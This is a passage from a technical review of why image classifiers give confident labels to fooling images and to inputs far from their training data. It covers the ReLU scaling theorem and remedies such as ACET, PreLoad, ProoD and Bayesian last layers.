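where the approximation assumes that the entries of d follow a bell curve. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so the step adds about 44ε|d|. Moving each pixel by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation shifts the gap by 4.4 times its typical size, which overturns almost any lead. Each pixel contributes very little, but thousands of them push in the same direction.

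Deep networks are not linear, and the step can also raise the score of a third class. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to happen more often when there are more classes, so their success rate may not hold for ImageNet.

They also argued that the elaborate geometry in Nguyen and colleagues' pictures came from the search method, and that those shapes were not uniquely able to fool a network. The later experiments support this. For the same class and the same network, the pattern generator produces regular designs, the direct encoding produces dense static, and SPOOF produces scattered dots, and the network often classifies them with similar confidence. A fooling image is therefore a poor guide to what a typical image in the class region looks like.

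All these experiments searched for images that the network would assign to a chosen class. If such a search succeeds for each of a thousand classes, then every class region extends far from that class's photographs. But the regions may differ in size, and an arbitrary strange image may be more likely to fall into some than others. In Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, the truck region was only one step away from the noise images but contained hardly any of them.

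### How much the images resemble their class

Most of the patterns are unrecognisable, but many contain a feature of their target class. Nguyen and colleagues point to an orange shape on blue for "starfish", red stitching on white for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". On MNIST, images for 1 tended to have vertical bars and images for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. The researchers explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, so adding the rest of the object does not raise the score.

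Many of the images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised the score. An image of a remote control with too many buttons can therefore score higher than one with a realistic number, which suggests that the network responds more to local features than to an object's overall structure.

Images for related classes also tend to look alike. In one run, the images for three kinds of lizard were similar, as were those for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. This is partly an effect of the algorithm, which lets descendants of one image take over several classes. But a descendant only takes over a class where it scores well, so an image that scored highly for one lizard must have been a good starting point for another. This is consistent with the network having similar weight vectors for similar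 classes. The evidence that the images are close to real lizards is weaker, because a different run produced quite different images for the same three classes.

The patterns scored lowest for cats and dogs, of which ImageNet has more than a hundred kinds. Nguyen and colleagues suggested two explanations but did not test which was right. One is that softmax divides the total probability between classes, so an image must score high for one breed and low for all its near relatives. The other is that the network was trained on so many images of cats and dogs that it learned them better.

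Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could detect the resemblance by showing 200 people 48 of the patterns and asking them to guess the network's label. Given a choice between that label and one taken at random from another image, people picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. People also beat chance when choosing among all 48 labels and when matching eight static images to class names. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people can detect meaningful features in these images.

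In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data using a different measure and found only modest agreement. People choosing from 48 labels agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. A few others, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence", looked like their class.

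Dujmović and colleagues then ran an experiment with harder alternatives. One image contained a glowing orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. People had to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can have a glowing orange part. Over ten images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With randomly chosen alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People could use the visible features to narrow the choice to a group of classes, but seldom to identify the one the network had picked. Agreement also depended on which fooling images represented the classes, since for the same ten classes it was well above chance with one set of images and below chance with another.

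### Scoring higher than real photographs

CLIP always chooses the nearest class by angle, but optimised images show that this kind of nearness guarantees little. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for a single image that would match many captions at once. At each step, their program improved the image's match with the caption it fitted worst.

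The first test used the titles of ten famous paintings, including "Mona Lisa", "Guernica" and "The Scream". CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The real paintings scored about 0.3 with their own titles, while the best optimised image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten. In a second test with 25 ImageNet classes, one optimised image scored higher on the class names than 99.9% of the real photographs in those classes did.

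One image can be close to many captions because the captions' vectors point in partly similar directions. If each of ten vectors has a cosine of 0.21 with each of the others, their average direction has a cosine of 0.54 with all ten. Photographs do not get that close to captions because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate parts of the space, a separation called the modality gap. An optimised image can cross part of this gap.

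Freiberger and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the two groups of vectors towards each other, by an amount chosen to preserve CLIP's accuracy as far as possible. The image that had outscored 99.9% of the photographs now outscored 3.2%. But a new image optimised for the shifted model outscored 63%, so the gap seems to account for only part of the problem. They also successfully optimised images against BLIP and SigLIP, two newer image-text models.

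As with the lizards, images optimised for some classes also scored highly for related ones. Freiberger and colleagues optimised an image for half of a set of dog-related terms, and it scored only slightly lower on the other half. They found the same for vegetables, motor vehicles and musical instruments. CLIP's space therefore preserves relationships between classes even when the image shows none of them.

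The effect does not require text. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, adapted the SPOOF search to CLIP and to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels or text. For DINOv3, they represented each ImageNet class by the average feature vector of 50 photographs, scaled to length 1. Because these class vectors all have the same length, choosing the class with the highest cosine similarity is equivalent to the nearest-class-mean rule. Their search, SPOOK, started from a white image and kept each random change that brought the image closer to the chosen class.

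| | CLIP, class names | DINOv3, class means |
|---|---|---|
| Median cosine, blank white image | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Median cosine, real photographs | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Median cosine, optimised image | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Colour values changed, on average | 0.29% | 0.61% |
| Chosen class is the nearest of 1,000 | 94.1% | 85.8% |

In DINOv3's feature space, an almost blank picture can be closer to the average beagle photograph than a typical beagle photograph is. The real photographs had a slight advantage in this comparison, since they were among those used to compute the average. Measured by the mean instead of the median, the real photographs were closer, at 0.58 to 0.54. When the researchers changed the same number of values at random, the chosen class was the nearest for only 0.1% of images, the rate expected by chance, so the closeness comes from the search and not from a natural similarity between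 blank images and beagles.

Gupta and colleagues also mixed a thousand of these images, one per class, into a collection of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. When they used CLIP to search the collection for each class name, the nearly blank image for that class ranked first in 32% of searches.

### Whether other networks agree

Other networks should also assign an image to the chosen class if it is close to that class in some general sense, but not if its high score depends on a peculiarity of one network. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by evolving patterns on one network and giving them to another. The table also includes results for Gupta and colleagues' nearly blank images.

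| Images | Made for | Tested on | Same class on top | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | AlexNet | AlexNet, new starting weights | 64.4% | 0.1% |
| Patterns | GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% | 0.1% |
| Patterns | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Patterns | LeNet (digits) | LeNet, new starting weights | 46.0% | 10% |
| Nearly blank | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Nearly blank | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
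| Nearly blank | DINOv3 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

With a thousand classes to choose from, 64% agreement is far too high to be a coincidence. The two separately trained copies of AlexNet must have learned many of the same features, and the patterns contain those features. Even the 17% to 21% agreement between different designs is around 200 times the chance rate. But classifiers of a different design still assigned about four out of five patterns to a different class, which should not happen to an image that is near a class in any sense that all good classifiers share.

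High confidence carried over to the second network less often than the label did. Both copies of AlexNet gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6% of the ImageNet patterns. When the copies agreed on the label, the one used in the search was more confident 97% of the time. The search had evidently tuned each image to the network it used, as well as to any features the two networks shared.

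The nearly blank images hardly transfer to other networks. A likely reason is that a pattern generator draws broad shapes and colours like those in photographs, and other networks respond to these too, while a search over single pixels can only exploit fine details of one network's arithmetic. The two studies used different kinds of network, so the drawing method may not explain the whole difference.

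*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) heavily altered real photographs and digits while keeping the network's original, correct label. At each step, the program changed the pixels to raise the network's score for that label. If the result was too close to the original image, the program moved it to a set minimum distance. A second network of a different design gave the same label to about 97% of the altered digits, 36% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% of the ImageNet photographs. The label depended more on the particular network when the images were more complex.

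Borji compared this with adding random noise of the same overall size. On CIFAR-10, at the largest distance, the second network still recognised 49% of the optimised images but only 15% of the noisy ones, so the optimised images had kept some information about their class. On ImageNet, the result reversed when Borji tested the images with CLIP, which recognised 33% of the optimised images and 61% of the noisy ones, although the original network still labelled every optimised image correctly.

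For many classes, a search that uses several networks at once can find images that fool all of them, although a search on one network usually does not. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns to raise the average probability from three ImageNet networks. After 4,000 generations, 231 classes had an image with at least 90% confidence, and the median confidence was 65%.

### Why class regions extend so far

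Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these images score highly because the classifiers are discriminative models, which learn p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Training places boundaries between the classes, and each class's region includes all the space on its side, even if its photographs occupy only a small part of it. An image can therefore be far from every photograph but deep inside a class's region, where confidence is high.

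A generative model learns the joint probability of images and labels:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x)

A generative model also provides p(x), which measures how likely an image x is. A fooling image should have a very low p(x), so a program could discount a confident label when p(x) is low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this idea on ImageNet because the generative models of the time did not work well on images of that size.

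Later work supports the claim about large regions. In Borji's experiment on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept the correct label with nearly 100% confidence at every distance tested, up to changes about as large as the image content itself. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the original photographs but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, for which they usually chose "cannot tell". The 8% figure comes from only 12 judgements.

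It is less certain that fooling images lie deep inside these regions. When Gupta and colleagues saved their nearly blank CLIP images as ordinary JPEG files, the share for which the chosen class ranked first fell from 94% to 14%. Cropping the outer edge to leave 90% of the width and height reduced it to 5%. When they gradually blended each image into a real photograph of its class, the match with the class usually dropped sharply before rising again, although both endpoints matched well. These images seem to lie in small pockets cut off from the photographs. However, JPEG compression and cropping are severe tests for an image made of isolated pixels, and the patterns may withstand them better.

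The generative part of the hypothesis has less support. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a generative model of MNIST digits mislabelled 97.5% of slightly altered digits, and concluded that being generative is not enough to protect a model. This result weakens the general idea but doesn't test Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, because that remedy depends on p(x) and the experiment measured only the model's labels.

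### Training against fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether training a network on fooling images would protect it against new ones. They added an eleventh class to MNIST, filled it with 6,000 patterns that had fooled LeNet, and trained a new network on the enlarged set. They then evolved new patterns against that network, added 1,000 of them to the extra class, and repeated the process until they had trained 15 networks in all. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The networks' median confidence in new fooling images fell to 73% for the fourth network and 76% for the seventh, but was back at 99% for the fifteenth.

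On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 patterns in a 1,001st "fooling" class reduced the classifier's median confidence on newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. Accuracy on real photographs did not change. The fooling class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class, and without this extra weight, retraining did not prevent fooling.

The ImageNet network had probably learned to recognise the drawing style. Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, which came from the same kind of pattern generator but had not been used in its training, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The researchers suspect that smooth computer-drawn patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why the remedy failed on MNIST.

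Experiments by Gupta and colleagues in 2025 suggest that this protection is narrow. They added a fooling class to each of their three ImageNet networks and retrained only the last layer. Median confidence for static fell from 79.5% to 2.6% on ResNet-50, but stayed above 99% on AlexNet and the transformer. Patterns fooled the networks about as well as before. SPOOF images reached at least 97% on all three networks when the search could make up to 150,000 attempts instead of 50,000. Nguyen and colleagues got a much larger drop for patterns, possibly because they trained their second network in full. When only the last layer changes, the feature vectors stay the same, and a search can still find images whose features fit a known class.

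Goodfellow and colleagues also found that their maxout network, which made no errors on plain Gaussian noise, still gave confident labels to noise altered by one optimised step.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from real images with small changes designed to mislead it, does not solve the problem either. Borji tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. It correctly labelled 45% of images altered by a standard attack, while an ordinary network labelled none correctly. But the search for unrecognisable images that keep their label succeeded every time on both networks. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same label for images close to a real one, but does not penalise it for also giving that label to images far from it.

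## What happens as an image is scaled away from the data

Optimised images show that class regions extend far from the photographs, but each search finds only the kind of image it is set up to look for. A simpler way to leave the data is to multiply every pixel value by the same number, α. Doubling the values brightens a picture, and multiplying them by a thousand pushes most of them far beyond the range an image file can store. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every starting image, a common type of network approaches complete confidence in one class as α grows. The proof also identifies the class, which need not be the nearest one.

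### Why the network becomes linear

The theorem concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. For any given image, each unit is therefore either on or off. An off unit adds nothing to the next layer, and an on unit passes its sum along unchanged. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which combine into a single linear map:

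logits = Vx + a

Here x is the list of pixel values, V is a table with one row of pixel weights for each class, and a is a list of constants, one for each class. Networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling also fit this description.

A different image may switch some units on or off, which changes V and a. Images with the same pattern of on and off units satisfy the same list of conditions, one per unit, each stating whether a weighted sum is positive. These images fill a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity in some directions. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of polytopes is finite.

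The scaled copies αx of an image form a ray that starts at the origin, where every value is zero. Each polytope is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a ray that leaves a polytope cannot return. Because there are finitely many polytopes, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. The same V and a then apply for all larger α.

This argument doesn't show how far out the last polytope begins, but the network can become nearly linear well before that point. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks to fit various curves and examined their predictions along rays extending beyond the training range. Straight lines fit these predictions with R² above 0.99, starting almost at the edge of the data.

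### The theorem

In the last polytope, let v_k be the row of V for class k, and a_k its constant. The lead of class k over class l at the image αx is

α (v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

The second part is fixed, while the first grows in proportion to α. If class k has the largest dot product v_k·x, its lead over every other class grows without limit. Softmax gives it the probability

1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes)

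which tends to 1.

The exact theorem applies when no polytope's V contains two identical rows. In that case, for "almost any" image x and any ε > 0, there is a scaling factor α and a class k whose probability at αx is at least 1 − ε, and this probability tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

"Almost any" excludes images for which two different rows tie for the largest dot product. These images lie on flat surfaces with no volume, so an image drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. But two identical rows would tie for every image in the polytope. If they tied for the largest dot product, their classes would split the probability in a fixed ratio however far the image was scaled, and neither class's probability would approach 1.

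Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and can hardly imagine it failing in a normally trained network unless the output is constant. They add that if the condition did fail in one polytope, the theorem would still apply to images outside that polytope.

The earlier two-class example, with weight vectors (2, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, meets the condition. Its three points lie on the same ray.

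| Point | Logit of A | Logit of B | Confidence in A | Distance to A's mean | Distance to B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1) | 1.2 | 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| (6, 10) | 12 | 10 | 88% | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| (30, 50) | 60 | 50 | 99.995% | 57.8 | 57.5 |

All three points are closer to B's mean than to A's, and closer in angle to B's weight vector, but the classifier assigns them all to A. The probability it gives A rises to almost 1 as the distances to the two means become almost equal.

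Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence as the input is scaled up. Dividing by 10 lowers the confidence at (30, 50) to 73%, but at (300, 500) it is back to 99.995%. Hein and colleagues note that, for the same reason, rejecting low-confidence images will not catch these inputs.

### How direction selects the winner

Multiplying an image x by a positive factor α changes its distance from the origin but not its direction. As α grows, the network's biases matter less, and far enough out, direction alone decides the class. According to *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026), if a network has one hidden layer, its output at αx, divided by α, tends to a sum that contains the weights but no biases.

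Deeper ReLU networks behave the same way. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so scaling an image by α has the same effect on the label as dividing every bias in the network by α. As α grows, these biases approach zero. Barring ties, for large enough α, the network assigns the scaled image the class it would give the original image if all its biases were zero.

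Scaling up an image can change its label before the label becomes constant. If class B in the example had a bias of 1, B would win by 2 to 1.2 at (0.6, 1). The classes would tie at (3, 5), and A would win at every larger scale, with 73% confidence at (6, 10).

At αx, the nearest-class-mean rule picks the class with the largest α m·x − ½|m|², where m is here the average image of a class. The second term stays fixed as α grows, so far from the data the nearest mean is the one with the largest m·x. The network chooses the class with the largest v·x. The two rules agree far along a ray if the same class has the largest value of both, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. In the example, v·x at (6, 10) is 12 for A and 10 for B, while m·x is 6 for A and 10 for B, so far along this ray the network chooses A although B's mean is nearer. A rule that picks the row with the smallest angle to x can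 also give a different answer from the network's, unless the rows have equal lengths.

Training does not correct such disagreements, because no training images lie in the far part of the outermost polytopes. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network continues the linear map it had at the edge of the data. The rows of that map are still a product of training. Xu and colleagues proved, for very wide networks with one hidden layer trained on squared error, that the final slope along a ray depends on both the training data and the direction. They also proved that such networks learn a linear function correctly everywhere if they have enough training data covering every direction from the origin. Photographs cover only a small part of the possible directions, and a photograph multiplied by a thousand has no defined correct label. The class that wins far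 from the data is therefore not arbitrary, but it has no effect on the training loss.

### Networks that become less confident with distance

Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for radial-basis-function (RBF) networks, which explains why the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' noise experiment never made a confident error. The network in the theorem compares an input x with every training image x_l and gives class k the score

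f_k(x) = sum over l of c_kl e^(−γ|x − x_l|²)

where c_kl is the weight that class k gives to training image l, and γ controls how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. Far from all the training images, every score is close to zero. The differences between scores are then close to zero too, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

The theorem makes "far" exact. Let K be the number of classes and r the distance from x to the nearest training image. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the training images, and let C be the largest of these totals. If

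r² ≥ (1/γ) log(C / log(1 + Kε))

then every class's probability lies within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1 and C = 100, for instance, every probability is between 9% and 11% once the nearest training image is at least 2.64 away.

Far enough along a ray, the term for the nearest training image in the RBF network's formula is much larger than all the others, because the exponential turns a difference in squared distance into a huge ratio. The network therefore chooses the class that gives that image the most weight, which is normally the image's own class. This means an RBF network tends to assign a distant input to the nearest known class in pixel space, but with almost no confidence, whereas a ReLU network can be almost certain of a class that isn't the nearest.

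### How much of this applies to real images

Pixel values have a maximum, here 1, so real images cannot be scaled up indefinitely. An image that already contains a pure white pixel cannot be scaled up at all. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply within these limits, and they tested what happens there.

They generated images of uniform random noise and, for each one, found the smallest scaling factor α of at least 1 that gave 99.9% confidence. They then returned the scaled images to the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence. The table includes networks trained with ACET, a remedy described below. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

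| Training images | Median α, ordinary network | Over 95% confidence in valid range | Median α, ACET | Over 95% confidence in valid range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10^15 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

The ordinary networks were still highly confident about nearly all the images after their values were cut off to fit the valid range. But cutting off the values also moves an image away from its ray. At the CIFAR-10 median of 8.1, about 88% of the noise values become exactly 1, which leaves a mostly saturated picture with scattered darker values. The theorem does not predict high confidence for such a picture, so this result is further evidence of overconfidence on strange images but does not confirm the theorem. The experiment measured only confidence, so it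 cannot show whether the winning classes were the nearest.

The limit on pixel values offers less protection when a classifier also receives other numbers as input. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) studied classifiers that predict the severity of the disease from a brain scan and a date. The scan's values stay within their usual range, but the date can move further from the training period. Their training data came from 2005 to 2008, and their later test data from 2016 to 2025.

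The theorem can be extended to cases where only some of the inputs are scaled. The unscaled inputs add a constant to each sum in the first layer, so they act as extra biases. What remains is an ordinary ReLU network that takes only the scaled inputs, and the original theorem applies to it if the rows of V differ in the columns for those inputs. This is usually true, but it doesn't follow from the full rows being different. The result also holds for networks that adjust their last-layer weights to a patient's medical history. The history changes where the polytopes lie and how much scaling it takes for confidence to become extreme, but it doesn't change the limit.

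### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods to reduce overconfidence. The simpler one, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), makes half of each training batch noise images. These are either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled, and both kinds are blurred and then stretched to full contrast. The training loss includes a penalty that rises with the largest class probability on each noise image, so the penalty is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability.

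The other method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), searches near each noise image for a version that gives the network high confidence, then trains the network to be less confident on it. The search takes 40 steps and can change each pixel value by up to 0.3. The researchers used a stronger, 200-step search for testing. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where an even spread across the ten classes would give 10%.

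| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst case near noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Neither method made the classifier less accurate on CIFAR-10. CEDA solved the problem for plain noise but not for the images around it, except on MNIST, where worst-case confidence also fell from 100% to 10.2%. Both methods made the network less confident about images of house numbers, which it had never seen in training. They had no effect on its confidence about CIFAR-100 photographs, which are similar in style to CIFAR-10's but belong to different classes.

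ACET cannot prevent high confidence far from the data, because it changes the network's weights but the network remains piecewise linear. In the scaling experiment on CIFAR-100, none of the images in the valid range received over 95% confidence after ACET training, but confidence still reached 99.9% at a median scaling factor of 9.9.

ACET's protection near unfamiliar images may also be weaker than it first appeared. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained ACET on CIFAR-10, using varied photographs instead of noise, and attacked it with several kinds of search. Without an attack, a CIFAR-10 photograph received higher confidence than a house number 99.3% of the time. This fell to 4.6% when the search could change each value of the house-number image by up to 0.01.

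### Adding a class that dominates far away

Adding an ordinary "none of these" class doesn't escape the theorem either. The new class gets its own row in V, and in some directions another class's row may still have the largest dot product with the image. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this by giving the extra class a different kind of logit. Their method, PreLoad, squares each entry of the feature vector h and computes

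w·h² + b

with every entry of w positive. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to α, while this one grows in proportion to α² as long as the feature vector keeps getting longer.

Rashid and colleagues proved that with this extra class, no original class's probability can tend to 1 along a ray, whatever kind of network computes the feature vector. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in the original theorem, they also proved that for almost any input, the extra class's probability tends to 1 as the input is scaled up.

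The extra class may win only far from the data. Suppose that in the two-class example it has weights (0.01, 0.01) on the squared coordinates and no bias. At (30, 50), its logit is 34 against 60 for A, so the classifier is still 99.995% confident in A. At (60, 100), its logit is 136 against 120 for A, and the extra class wins. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train the extra class on a large collection of unrelated pictures, to help it recognise unfamiliar images near the data.

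They tested networks on random noise multiplied by 10,000, and on noise moved by 10,000 in a random direction. For each network, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of real test images and measured how many of the unfamiliar images it also accepted. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs. The last column averages results over six sets of more realistic unfamiliar images, including photographs and ordinary noise.

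| Method | Scaled noise accepted | Random directions accepted | Realistic sets accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| Training for even probabilities on unrelated pictures | 100% | 100% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Density of feature vectors | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |

Training did not constrain the ordinary extra class on the outermost rows, where its results were 20% for scaled noise and 40% for random directions, with error bars of 20 and 24.5 points. If the bars are standard errors, these figures exactly match what would result if one of the five runs had accepted all the scaled noise and two had accepted all the random directions, with the other runs accepting none in each case. Whether the extra class wins far from the data would then depend on the training run, even though all five runs used the same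 design and data.

PreLoad removes that uncertainty, but on the realistic sets it did no better than the ordinary extra class. The density method was also perfect far from the data but much worse on realistic images. Behaviour at a distance of 10,000 evidently poorly predicts behaviour on images that a camera or drawing program could produce.

### Other ways to limit confidence

Meinke and colleagues' own method, ProoD, makes the probabilities even instead of adding a class. A second network estimates the probability q that an image comes from the same source as the training images. The final probability of each of the K classes is

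q × (the classifier's probability) + (1 − q)/K

The second network's last-layer weights are all negative, and the ReLU outputs they multiply are never negative. If any of those outputs keeps growing along a ray, q tends to 0 and every class's probability tends to 1/K. Because the formula treats all classes alike, ProoD corrects the confidence without changing the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, ProoD was 94.99% accurate, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

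A Bayesian approach treats the weights as uncertain and averages the predictions over many plausible values. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that doing this in the last layer alone limits confidence far from the data, with a proof for two classes and experiments for more. Confidence is limited because the uncertainty about the logits grows with distance, as the logits do. Suppose A's lead over B in the example is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.2α. However large α becomes, A leads in only 84% of the plausible cases, so the average confidence tends to 84%. Hoffmann and Klein use such a last layer to reduce overconfidence about distant dates.

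A limit of 84% may still be far too high for a meaningless input. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) made the uncertainty grow faster than the logits by adding, in effect, infinitely many ReLU features. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance from the data instead of the square, and the class probabilities approach equality as the distance increases.

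The property that makes softmax overconfident can also help detect distant inputs. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which concerns predictions about single cells, restates a theorem based on the same argument about rays. In the last polytope the ray enters, the feature vector moves along a straight line, and it keeps getting longer if the rows of the polytope's linear map are independent. A score based on the density of training examples around the feature vector therefore tends to zero, while a softmax classifier on the same features usually becomes more certain.

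### Newer network designs

Many current networks, including most transformers, replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. These networks lack the theorem's polytopes, but their outputs can grow in a similar way. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with 64 GELU units to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. At 200 and −200, its outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, which fit straight-line growth but are far below the correct value of 40,000. Of 15 networks of different sizes, 14 had outputs that grew without limit in both directions. These networks predicted a single number, but logits that grow in this way would lead to the same extreme confidence.

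Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, has a larger effect. It rescales each input's values in a layer to a fixed average and spread, which cancels their growth as α increases. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits of such networks stay bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation, common in older image classifiers, keeps values within bounds only for images like those in training, so it doesn't prevent this growth.

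Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a stronger result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within one limit for all possible inputs. Without layer normalisation, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The researchers also show that no single limit covers all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well, so the result depends on how training selects the weights.

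Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. In the two-class example, a logit lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Layer normalisation also doesn't make the label more likely to be the nearest class, because the direction of the ray still determines the values at which the logits settle. However, it allows a network to become less confident as images move away from the training data, as many networks do on heavily corrupted photographs.

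## Heavily corrupted images and the drift towards an average prediction

Heavy noise or blur takes a photograph away from the training data without making its pixel values much larger, since they stay between 0 and 1. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often become less confident on such images, whereas they become more confident far along a ray. As inputs become less familiar, the predictions drift towards one fixed answer, which is usually close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input.

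### The best answer without an input

Kang and colleagues call this fixed answer the optimal constant solution. For N training examples with correct answers y_1 to y_N and a loss L, it is the output f that minimises

(1/N) × (L(f, y_1) + … + L(f, y_N))

The formula does not include the images, so the best constant prediction f depends only on the loss and the training labels. With the usual classification loss, f gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. If a network is trained on 70% cats, 20% dogs and 10% horses, f assigns those probabilities to every image. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so f assigns 10% to each.

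An even spread over the classes could also be explained more simply by the network's outputs becoming small, since logits of zero give 10% each too. Kang and colleagues checked this with networks that output a mean and a variance, using a loss based on the bell curve. Here the constant is the mean and variance of all the training answers. That variance is usually much larger than the one the network predicts for a familiar input, so the predicted variance has to grow to approach the constant. It grew both for pictures of the digit 6 at increasing rotations and for photographs of automobiles with increasing noise.

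### How they measured the drift

The main experiment covered eight datasets.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs with synthetic corruptions of increasing strength |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Sketches, and pictures in other artistic styles |
| Product pictures of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art |
| 17 classes of living things | Other subtypes of the same classes |
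| 26 classes of non-living things | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Skin lesion images | Images of patients from other countries |
| Photographs of faces, labelled with age | Blurred photographs |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users that the network misclassified |

For the six datasets with classes, the researchers trained both ordinary classifiers and networks that used squared error to predict a reward for each possible answer. The skin and face data have numerical labels, so the networks trained on them predicted a mean and a variance.

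Kang and colleagues scored how unfamiliar a set of images was by training a linear classifier to tell those images from the training set, using features from a separate ImageNet network. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that the unfamiliar images come from outside the training set. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

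They measured a classifier's distance from the constant with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

p_1 log(p_1/q_1) + … + p_K log(p_K/q_K)

where p_k is the network's probability for class k and q_k is the constant's. With ten equally common classes, a 99% confident prediction with the rest spread evenly is 2.22 from the constant, a 50% confident one is 0.51 away, and an even spread is at zero. Kang and colleagues calculated this for each image before averaging. Confident predictions of many different classes would therefore count as far from the constant, even if they averaged out to 10% per class.

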